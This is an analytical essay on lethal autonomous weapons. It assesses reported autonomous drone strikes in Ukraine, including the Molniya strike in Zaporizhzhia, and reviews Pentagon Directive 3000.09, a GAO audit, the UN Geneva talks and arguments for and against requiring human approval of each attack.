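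*Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, from the Ukrainian news site Главком, gives the fullest version. About two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine, a unit launched ten quadcopters towards the front. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode meant to search a set area and destroy whatever their recognition software picked out. Operators had no video and could not intervene. Crews flying piloted drones over the area afterwards saw several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

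This is close to the "kill box" that American planners imagined for the StrikeStar aircraft in 1996, except that a commander could have recalled StrikeStar.

The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) calls confirmation unlikely because Ukraine officially fields no weapons that select and attack targets without a person. Accounts of the death toll differ slightly, with Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reporting two soldiers killed and Главком reporting "several".

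Kokhanovskyy may be repeating what others told him. РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"* notes that Aero Center had no connection with the test. He also has a stake in the subject. He wants the government to relax its ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and says officials are discussing this with defence companies. His company is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that two people could run, with an operator giving the final command.

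The inspection flights provided the only physical evidence anyone has described, and it is weak evidence of what the ten drones did. Artillery and piloted drones also kill soldiers and burn trucks near Chasiv Yar, so the bodies prove little unless somebody had surveyed the same ground just before the launch. If each drone could attack only once and no two hit the same target, two soldiers and a truck account for at most three of the ten. The others may have found nothing, crashed, or hit something that nobody reported.

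The claim is still plausible, because the technology existed in 2024 and one unit could have run a quick experiment. But it remains one man's account of a single test, and the Ukrainian officers who have spoken publicly describe a different practice. Major Danylo Polozhukho of the 3rd Army Corps, who had no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in the loop.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

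The evidence is much better for the second case. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, about 14 kilometres from the front line. It missed and blew up against a block of flats, close to people who had taken cover there. The blast fatally injured two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy, and Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19 and studying accounting.

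The drone was a Molniya, a fixed-wing type that Russia builds from plywood, aluminium tubes and foam. It can carry up to five kilograms of explosive and has a range of 30 to 60 kilometres, according to 24 Канал's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ*. Five days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, had reported a Molniya with no control antenna. According to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*, that drone carried only a camera and a computer, a setup he had previously seen only on the V2U.

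On 24 August, The New York Times published an investigation based on the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises their reasons for thinking that no human chose the final target:

- The drones carried cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator.
- The drone that killed the three flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
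- Each of the two wrecks shown to the reporters contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computer's memory was not encrypted, so the specialists could see the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that, they said, showed which objects it had learned to attack.

The first two points show only that nobody was flying the drone. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route to a fixed point, as a cruise missile does. The code is stronger evidence, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates does not need to recognise propane tanks.

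The code shows what the software could do, not what it did on that flight. The newspaper's report does not mention the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. According to Meduza's summary, the specialists read the memory of "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", which could mean that drone or another from the same campaign, while Rzeczpospolita reports that the two intact drones came from earlier attacks. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the strike the first documented case of civilians killed by a Russian drone of this kind, though Rzeczpospolita reports that she made this conditional on the findings holding up. Russia has not publicly confirmed that it uses autonomous targeting.

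So the drone very likely had no pilot, and it likely carried software that could choose its own target. The investigators' best guess is that it was heading for the propane tanks.

If they are right, people made most of the important decisions before launch. Operators chose the petrol station as the destination and loaded the images for the route. Someone had already decided that propane tanks were worth attacking and trained the software to find them. The software selected only which object at the station to hit, when, and from what direction.

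The software may well have recognised a propane tank correctly and then failed to reach it, so the strike is a poor example of software mistaking a civilian object for a military one. A pilot with a working link might have steered round the building, or seen the people beside it and turned away. But a pilot ordered to blow up a petrol station in a city might also have carried on, so a human in the loop protects civilians only if that person is trying to spare them.

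### What the published figures measure

Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. This figure leaves out misses, so ten times as many flights with the same accuracy would produce the same increase. The ministry also has an interest in presenting its technology as a success. In tests that month, each drone had to detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, lock on and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. This was a demanding test of homing, but it did not measure how often the software would pick a friendly or civilian vehicle if it had to choose.

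The Ukrainian company General Cherry announced the first interceptions of Molniyas with AI, which took place in late June. Інтерфакс-Україна's *У компанії "Генерал Черешня" заявили про перші успішні ураження російського безпілотника "Молнія"* reports soldiers' estimate that Russia launches up to ten at various times of day. The company sells the interceptors, and the number of launches does not show how many Molniyas hit their intended targets.

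Even if all ten drones had worked perfectly, the reported test near Chasiv Yar would provide little evidence of reliability. By the rule for trials without a failure, ten successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26 percent. The American launch ranges require a reliability of 0.999, which allows a failure rate of only 0.1 percent. An army that buys single-use plywood drones is also unlikely to give each one a second computer.

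Neither case involved software that keeps learning in service, as Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* notes. Engineers could therefore test a version and expect it to behave the same way in the field, at least in situations like those they tested. But smoke, snow, burnt-out wrecks and new camouflage keep creating different situations at the front, and the enemy deliberately creates more. In Zaporizhzhia, people have screened gas tanks with plastic sheets at different angles to confuse the cameras, according to Yeniçağ's *Savaş alanında korkutan milat*. This may save the tanks, but nobody outside the Russian programme can be sure what the software does when it reaches a petrol station and finds no tank.

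The Air Force's advisers reasoned in 1996 that a person should stay closely involved when surprises are common and there is little basis for trusting the system. Both conditions hold in this war, but the armies are reducing human involvement because the third condition, a working link, is missing.

### The military case

Approving each attack requires a link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, who heads an American association for AI, argues that the war has undermined all three. Jamming cuts the link, and where the link survives, operators report more engagements than they can properly review. Carey thinks an operator who approves a machine's targets within seconds is only formally endorsing the machine's judgement. The experience of Patriot crews in 2003 gives some support to that view.

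Drones that attack without a radio link are harder to detect. Many drone detectors work by picking up the signals between a drone and its pilot, and Beskrestnov warned that these detectors no longer protect anyone from the Molniya. Autonomy also reduces the need for pilots, who are scarce, and for transmissions that can give away their position.

The argument also depends on location. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces says drones make movement close to suicidal within about 25 kilometres of the front on either side. Few civilians drive there, so a moving vehicle is probably military.

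Most of the gain, however, comes from homing on a target that a person has chosen. Suppose jamming cuts the link to 60 of 100 piloted drones in the last 300 metres. If the pilots can lock on at 500 metres, nearly all of the 60 can still complete their attacks. Letting the software choose targets helps only where jamming cuts off the pilot's video before the drone is close enough to lock on, for example where the jammers reach two kilometres and the lock works only from 500 metres. An army in that position can let the software choose, but it can also develop cameras and trackers that lock on from further away.

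It can also replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone, which Carey accepts cannot be jammed. The cable adds weight and can snag or break, so it does not suit every mission. Anthony King, a researcher at the University of Exeter, told New Scientist that, ethics aside, human control remains the more effective method at this stage of the war. If he is right, the military case for full autonomy rests mostly on future drones.

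### Civilians, friendly troops and no recall

How often a searching drone attacks the wrong thing depends at least as much on what is in the area as on the software. To use invented figures, suppose the software accepts 90 percent of enemy vehicles and 2 percent of civilian vehicles as targets, and there are enough drones to attack every vehicle it accepts.

| 100 vehicles in the search area | Right attacks | Wrong attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong |
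| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 enemy, 5 civilian | 85.5 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 95 enemy, 5 friendly of the same type | 85.5 | 4.5 | 5% |
| 10 enemy, 90 civilian | 9 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 1 enemy, 99 civilian | 0.9 | 2 | 69% |

The first row gives the military argument, which is good but incomplete. In the second row, the other vehicles belong to the drone's own side. Russia and Ukraine both use many vehicles of the same Soviet design, so software that recognises the type accepts a friendly vehicle as readily as an enemy one, and one attack in 20 hits friendly troops. A person may do better by knowing where friendly units are, which a camera cannot show.

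Distance from the front is a poor guide to who is in an area. The petrol station in the last row was 14 kilometres from the front, well inside a belt 25 kilometres deep, but it was in Zaporizhzhia, a city that had about 700,000 inhabitants before the war.

Operators also cannot recall these drones if a patrol moves into the area after launch or a commander agrees to a local truce to collect the wounded. Aircraft that lose their links usually follow a procedure meant to bring them home, but these drones start without a link, so its absence does not trigger a return.

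Mistakes are also harder to discover. Small Wars Journal points out that such drones may leave no operator logs or video. If a drone hits a friendly trench, the survivors may blame the enemy, and the unit that launched it will keep trusting the software.

Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said in an interview that humanity is losing control in the current phase of AI weapons, though he called this a subjective opinion (relayed by TechRadar in *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*). His forces are among the world's heaviest users of such drones, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

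### What limits on area, time and target type can replace

People can still set limits before launching a drone that will operate without a link. Carey wants to tie the permitted degree of autonomy to mapped zones. Simpler limits are an area, a time after which the drone may not attack, and a list of permitted targets.

Limiting the area in which a drone may attack replaces part of a reviewer's judgement about the surroundings. If a commander has looked at a field that morning and found only enemy vehicles, the drone does not need to check for a school there. But it does need to track its own position accurately. If its position error grows by 2 percent of the distance flown since its last reliable fix, it may be 280 metres off after 14 kilometres. The planner then has to draw the boundary at least 280 metres from the nearest friendly trench, and where the two sides are only a few hundred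 metres apart, no usable area may remain.

A time limit partly makes up for the inability to recall a drone. It cannot bring the drone back when orders change, but it limits how long the drone can act on an old order. The quadcopters near Chasiv Yar reportedly took about ten minutes to arrive, so a commander would have needed to know that the area would stay free of friendly troops for that long and during the search afterwards. Small batteries help, since a drone that can fly for only half an hour cannot still be carrying out an order from the day before. When the time runs out, the drone can disarm itself and crash in a field, which is acceptable because only one cheap drone is lost.

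Limiting software to certain types of target helps protect civilians if the types are things civilians do not own. Software restricted to tanks and artillery will not target a bus unless it misidentifies the bus as a tank. An order to destroy everything in view removes this protection. Even with such limits, target types are based on what an object looks like, so they do not show whose side it is on or what the people in it are doing. The software could still attack a tank while its crew is climbing out to surrender. Where the permitted target is a person, the software would have to tell a fighter from a farmer and a wounded soldier from one lying in wait, which it cannot do from shape alone.

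In Zaporizhzhia, the people who launched the drone had apparently set two of these kinds of limit, restricting its area to a petrol station and its target type to propane tanks. The limits did not protect the people nearby, because whoever set them had chosen a civilian place and an object likely to explode.

Limits set before launch don't help anyone notice that a whole batch of drones is making the same mistake. A force can catch some of these mistakes by sending a few drones, inspecting the ground with piloted ones and only then sending more, much as the unit near Chasiv Yar reportedly did. A shared defect would then spoil, say, ten attacks instead of a thousand. But if piloted drones can reach the area and send back a clear picture, a person could often have used them to choose the targets.

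## What current and proposed rules require

Official rules also contain limits on area, time and target. The longest-standing national policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, from 2012. The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023 as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop.

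That text may no longer be in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, required an update within 90 days. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

The memorandum, which gives some idea of what an update should contain, requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Reliability and robustness are part of system integrity. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to positive control. Trump also wants to prevent suppliers from disabling a system that the armed forces depend on. The memorandum does not require a person to approve an attack. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could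 put American and allied troops at risk. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the danger if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgment.

### The provisions of the 2023 directive

The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets by themselves once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its main provisions serve the two purposes of human control as follows.

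| Provision | What the 2023 text requires | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgment | Designs and training that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment | Positive control |
| Testing | Realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, and further tests after changes | System integrity |
| Minimising failures | Unintended attacks reduced to "acceptable levels" | System integrity |
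| Ending an engagement | The weapon finishes within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks the operator | Positive control |
| Degraded communications | No separate rule, only a mention among the causes of failure | System integrity |
| Controls and displays | Clear information on the system's status and on how to switch functions on and off | Both |
| Senior review | Approval by three senior officials before development and again before fielding | Both, checked in advance |

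The testing rules cover much of what can go wrong. Testers must look for behaviour that nobody anticipated, and the armed service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more tests. For weapons that need senior review, testers must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement is sensible, but each quick correction produces a new version that has had little testing.

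The directive's definition of failure includes broken equipment, coding errors, jamming, decoys, human error and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". It therefore covers both surprises (u × m) and faults (f) in the opening model. But the directive doesn't give a number for "acceptable levels", whereas the launch ranges require a reliability of 0.999. It leaves the Pentagon's research office to set minimum thresholds.

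The display rule requires the screen to show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. This might have saved a life in 2003. In Hawley's account of that year's F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director did not realise that a launcher would fire as soon as he made it ready.

### What happens when the link fails

The first version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had a separate rule for lost communications. If communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle was not allowed to select and attack any target that an authorised person had not already selected. The department dropped this rule in 2023.

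The change matters less than it seems because both the 2012 and 2023 texts require senior review for a drone that starts choosing its own targets when it loses its link. Such a drone counts as having an autonomous mode, and either version allows it if the reviewers approve it. But the 2023 text no longer gives designers a clear instruction.

The rule on ending an engagement partly fills the gap. A weapon that cannot finish within the intended time and area must stop or ask the operator, and without a link it can only stop. A drone still within its limits may continue, which is roughly the time-limited permission that suits an attack on a fixed target. However, the directive sets no maximum for either limit, so a commander could allow twelve hours and 500 square kilometres, and the rule would then rarely end an engagement.

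### Reviews and exemptions

Before development, the senior reviewers are the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pentagon's heads of policy and research. Before fielding, the head of acquisition replaces the head of research. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are systems that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment. The most important exemption is for operator-supervised defences that protect bases or crewed vehicles from attacks too fast or too numerous to handle one by one. These defences may select only "materiel" (objects) as targets. An aircraft is an object even with a pilot inside, so the exemption apparently extends to a Patriot battery firing automatically at aircraft. Such a system must still pass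 the ordinary tests.

In 2023 the Pentagon extended this exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, where the argument for firing without approval is much weaker. Waiting too long for approval may kill hundreds of sailors on a crewed ship, but on an uncrewed boat the Navy loses only the boat, and a wrong shot does the same harm in both cases.

The deputy defence secretary may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 rules did not allow this waiver to cover the legal review. The 2023 rules omit that exception, although another paragraph still requires legal reviews.

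Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard's human rights clinic called for limits on waivers and for transparent reviews. They also noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones. In September 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot tell what the reviewers have accepted as "appropriate" judgment.

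### Whether to give up the loop

Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the human-in-the-loop requirement a myth. He explains that his Pentagon office deliberately omitted the phrase when it rewrote the directive. He defines human judgment as an informed decision by an accountable person before anyone uses force, but that person need not approve each shot. He accepts loop language only for nuclear weapons, though he still finds it awkward in that context.

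Horowitz's first example is Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects Navy ships at close range. An operator normally controls it, but can switch it to automatic when there are too many threats to track. A commander has authorised the ship's defence and the operator has chosen the mode, so people have exercised judgment before the gun fires. His second example is a future air-to-air missile that uses image recognition to search for its target and can't be called back. He compares it with current radar-guided missiles and thinks the main difference is a smarter seeker.

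He admits that other cases are harder. He would hold a commander responsible for the attacks of an uncrewed aircraft that the commander had authorised to hunt enemy bombers. He expects an autonomous tank to need much more oversight, because its targets and circumstances would vary so much. His rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield. The Air Force's advisers similarly held in 1996 that people matter most where surprises are common.

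Horowitz is persuasive about weapons that strike within a minute or so of launch, since a commander's judgment will seldom go out of date that fast, but less so about an aircraft that hunts for hours. A truce could begin or a hospital convoy could set out after launch, and the last human decision would not have accounted for it. He also overstates Phalanx's record when he writes that the Navy has used it safely for decades. In February 1991, a Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate Jarrett fired at chaff, metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse radar, and hit the Missouri.

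Pentagon officials still use the phrase "human in the loop", which Horowitz wants to retire. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. In the doctrine, the Pentagon describes present systems as "human in the loop" and expects a move to systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. It also says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". Asked about this, a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". That may be true of present practice, but it leaves the Pentagon to decide which decisions are critical.

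Major Jason DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, also wants the Pentagon to stop judging AI by the loop. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, has four objections:

- People can draw the loop wherever they like. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering, but on the loop if it covers only the car's speed. Observers might likewise disagree about a fighter pilot who gives an uncrewed wingman a general order.
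- The phrase sets no standard for the quality of a person's involvement.
- It draws attention away from the people who shaped the decision earlier, and tempts policymakers to add a person at the end.
- It suits a single, self-contained decision better than a process in which many people and machines influence each other.

The first objection is much weaker if the speaker names the action, such as weapon release. The second is the strongest, because a reviewer who approves everything the machine proposes is still in the loop. The Minab strike supports the third, because according to the officials, the error had been in the database for years before anyone approved the target.

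As a replacement, DiNapoli proposes meaningful human control, which the Pentagon would establish at several stages of a system's development and use. He thinks the Pentagon already applies this standard, but in a disjointed way. Horowitz objects that many guided weapons in service would not meet it, and reports that the United States has consistently opposed the phrase for this reason.

The terms "meaningful" and "appropriate" give engineers little guidance without further rules. "Human in the loop" is easier to test, because an inspector can check whether a weapon fires when its operator does nothing. The term is therefore worth keeping as a description, but a rule that requires only a human in the loop does not ensure that the human provides a useful check.

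### The dispute over definitions in July 2026

The order to update the directive started an argument about what it should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes defining an autonomous weapon more broadly, to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (24 July 2026), Noah Tan argues for clarifying the existing definitions instead.

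The directive covers only weapons, so it probably excludes planning programs such as Maven. Under the broader definition, Maven might have to meet the directive's testing rules. It still would not need senior review as long as people selected the targets, because semi-autonomous systems are exempt. Ordinary tests might not have exposed the problem at Minab, since testers would have had to deliberately give the program outdated records and see whether anyone noticed.

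Tan agrees that the directive should account for AI in planning and command, but his most useful criticism concerns its rule on target groups. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of one model. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear under the directive whether the drones may hunt them one by one, and Tan thinks this would arguably break the connection to the commander's judgment.

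The problem grows with the delay. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can be 10 kilometres away after 20 minutes, so the formation could be anywhere within about 314 square kilometres, possibly mixed with tanks the commander has never seen. After five minutes, the area is only about 20 square kilometres. The update could solve much of this problem by making a selection expire after a set time, or as soon as the group breaks up.

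Tan also observes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable for a policy covering everything from ship defences to tanks, but it leaves the strictness of the rule to whoever applies it.

### The watchdog's report on ten AI projects

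The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on 14 October 2026 on how the Pentagon follows its own AI guidelines. Its auditors surveyed ten officials, each from a different project, about tools that identify targets, process surveillance or support tactical decisions. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects. The public radio account, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, gives these figures:

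- Six of the ten officials said that their teams had identified risks in using the projects in real operations.
- Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.
- The division that helps teach the principles was authorised to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and it was unlikely to fill the rest.

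The six principles come from a 2021 memo and are separate from Directive 3000.09. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said they were not binding rules. Most of the projects had at least begun to follow them, and some were at an early stage. Identifying risks is a good sign, since a team that found none probably would not have looked carefully.

Ten projects are too few to generalize from. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The answers on monitoring are still worrying, because the argument for relaxing human approval depends on somebody noticing when a system starts to fail, and there are three staff for over 300 projects.

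The GAO recommended that the Pentagon clarify the duties of its AI oversight office and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed, but had done neither by 22 October. Hegseth had said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

### The Geneva talks

The United Nations discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

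In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument. They did not settle its legal status, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). In 2023, the group had agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Its 2025 drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term with the one campaigners prefer.

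The review conference of 16–20 November was supposed to decide what to do with the elements. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Diplomats told the Greek site InfoCom (2026) that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections. The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday without a binding agreement.

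The delegates gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. The mandate goes further than open-ended discussion, but the states that opposed binding rules in November can oppose them again in 2028.

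Some observers and former officers therefore think governments should be ready to negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did this in 1997 and 2008. Most countries joined both treaties, but the United States, Russia and Israel joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could influence manufacturers and allies, but it would not bind the three main opponents.

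The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome, pointing out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee in October. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and on those whose effects users cannot adequately predict, with restrictions on the rest. Under its 2021 position, the remaining weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where there are no civilians. Armed forces would have to limit how long, how often and over what area each weapon could attack. People would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

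Most of these limits fit the idea that control should be stricter where surprises are common. The ban on unpredictable weapons concerns system integrity, while the limits on time and area preserve some positive control. Russia's drone at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station would have violated at least two of the limits, since propane tanks are not military by nature and civilians were nearby. The rule on supervision would also rule out most drones that search without a link, even over an empty battlefield. The ban on targeting people is different because it would apply however well the weapon worked.

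### Whether the requirement should weaken as trust grows

*Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020) distinguishes three functions of human control. A person can act as a fail-safe who stops a malfunction from harming civilians. Human control also ensures that somebody can be held responsible for an unlawful attack, and that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives.

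The need for a fail-safe shrinks as a weapon becomes more reliable. As in the opening model, the fail-safe then prevents fewer wrong actions but still blocks about as many right ones, so at some point it does more harm than good. This applies only to reliability demonstrated under the conditions of use, because a crew can grow more confident in a weapon that has not improved.

A more reliable weapon makes fewer wrong attacks, but it may be harder to hold anyone accountable for each one. If a commander sends a weapon that misidentifies one target in ten into a town, a court can call this reckless. If the weapon misidentifies one in 100,000 and has a valid certificate, the commander has acted reasonably, and perhaps the engineers and certifiers have too, so the victims' families may find that nobody is at fault.

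Requiring a person to approve each shot is a poor way to ensure accountability, because an operator with ten seconds to decide and only the machine's own display to rely on may take the blame for an error they could not have caught. Better records and a named commander would do more. Governments could also accept liability without fault, as the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016). Accountability is therefore a lasting reason for rules about people, but only a weak reason to require approval of every shot.

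The moral argument does not depend on error rates. If it is wrong for a machine to decide that a person should die, it is wrong even when the machine picks the right person every time. Critics answer that a soldier who fires artillery at map coordinates may never learn who was there, and that the moral decision lies in giving the order. This reply is fair for an attack on a known group of tanks, but it is weaker when software searches a district for hours and picks out individuals, because no human has made a decision about any of them. The moral argument also requires more than human approval, because a person who confirms targets without thinking is hardly exercising moral agency.

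People who would accept a more accurate machine have a serious answer to the arguments about moral agency and accountability. If soldiers make ten wrong attacks in 1,000 and a machine makes five, insisting on soldiers results in five more wrong attacks per 1,000. The people hit in those attacks would gain little from knowing that a moral agent had chosen them or that a court could punish someone. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might behave better than soldiers because they feel neither fear nor anger. Mary Cummings's proposal to certify weapons instead of controlling each use rests on a similar comparison.

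The comparison needs two corrections. First, the alternative to a machine alone is often the same machine with a person checking it. Even a poor checker who catches 20 percent of the errors would reduce five wrong attacks to four, so the machine alone is better only if the check causes harmful delays or blocks too many right attacks. Second, the number of attacks may change. If the machine makes attacking so cheap that an army carries out 3,000 attacks instead of 1,000, 15 will be wrong, compared with the soldiers' ten.

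Neither correction refutes the argument. If a ship's missile defence is demonstrably more accurate without a person approving each shot, requiring approval would lead to more deaths, and the moral objection hardly applies because the targets are unoccupied missiles. It is reasonable to trust such a system to fire without approval. When the targets are people, a lower error rate addresses only the fail-safe argument, and governments still have to decide the moral question.

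### Certificates and mapped zones

Michael Carey argues that the Ukraine war has undermined human approval. He proposes linking autonomy to trust more precisely, by basing a weapon's permitted degree of autonomy on its demonstrated capabilities and on mapped zones that are valid for a limited time.

An army might, for instance, certify a drone to recognise tanks in open country by day. After a reconnaissance flight has found no civilians along a stretch of the front, the commander could let the drone choose which tanks to attack there for 30 minutes. In the next village, an operator would have to approve each target, and the drone could not attack anywhere else.

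This fits the two conditions that should determine how strict control is. The certificate measures trust in the weapon's integrity, and the zone reflects how likely the weapon is to meet something unexpected. A simple onboard monitor can enforce limits on position and time, which is much easier than checking for "appropriate" judgment. The Pentagon's directive already contains a coarser version, which requires a new review of an approved weapon if its surroundings or targets change substantially.

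One weakness is that zones go out of date. If civilians enter an empty area at random, on average once every ten hours, the chance that some have arrived is about 5 percent after 30 minutes, 10 percent after an hour and 45 percent after six hours. A zone may also be wrong from the start if its planners rely on old images, as they reportedly did at Minab.

An enemy who works out where the zones are can exploit them. Parking tanks in villages, where each attack needs approval and possibly a working communications link, would protect the tanks and endanger the villagers. False satellite signals could also make a drone calculate that it is inside a zone when it is over a village.

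Certification would also be slow. Five types of target, four of terrain and three of weather make 60 combinations. Showing a failure rate below about one in 100 takes roughly 300 trials without a failure for each combination, or 18,000 in all. At ten trials a day, this would take almost five years, and an update to the recognition software could invalidate much of the work. Testers could save time by assuming that results from one terrain apply to another, but that assumption may be wrong in the cases that matter.

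Someone also has to issue the certificates and map the zones. A launch range approves the safety system and has no stake in whether a particular rocket reaches orbit. In war, the officer drawing the zone may also want the attack, and would then be tempted to make the zone larger or let it last longer. An army could require a second officer to approve each zone, but the other side still couldn't check a drone's software or the limits loaded into it. An international agreement on zones would therefore depend largely on trusting each army to follow it.
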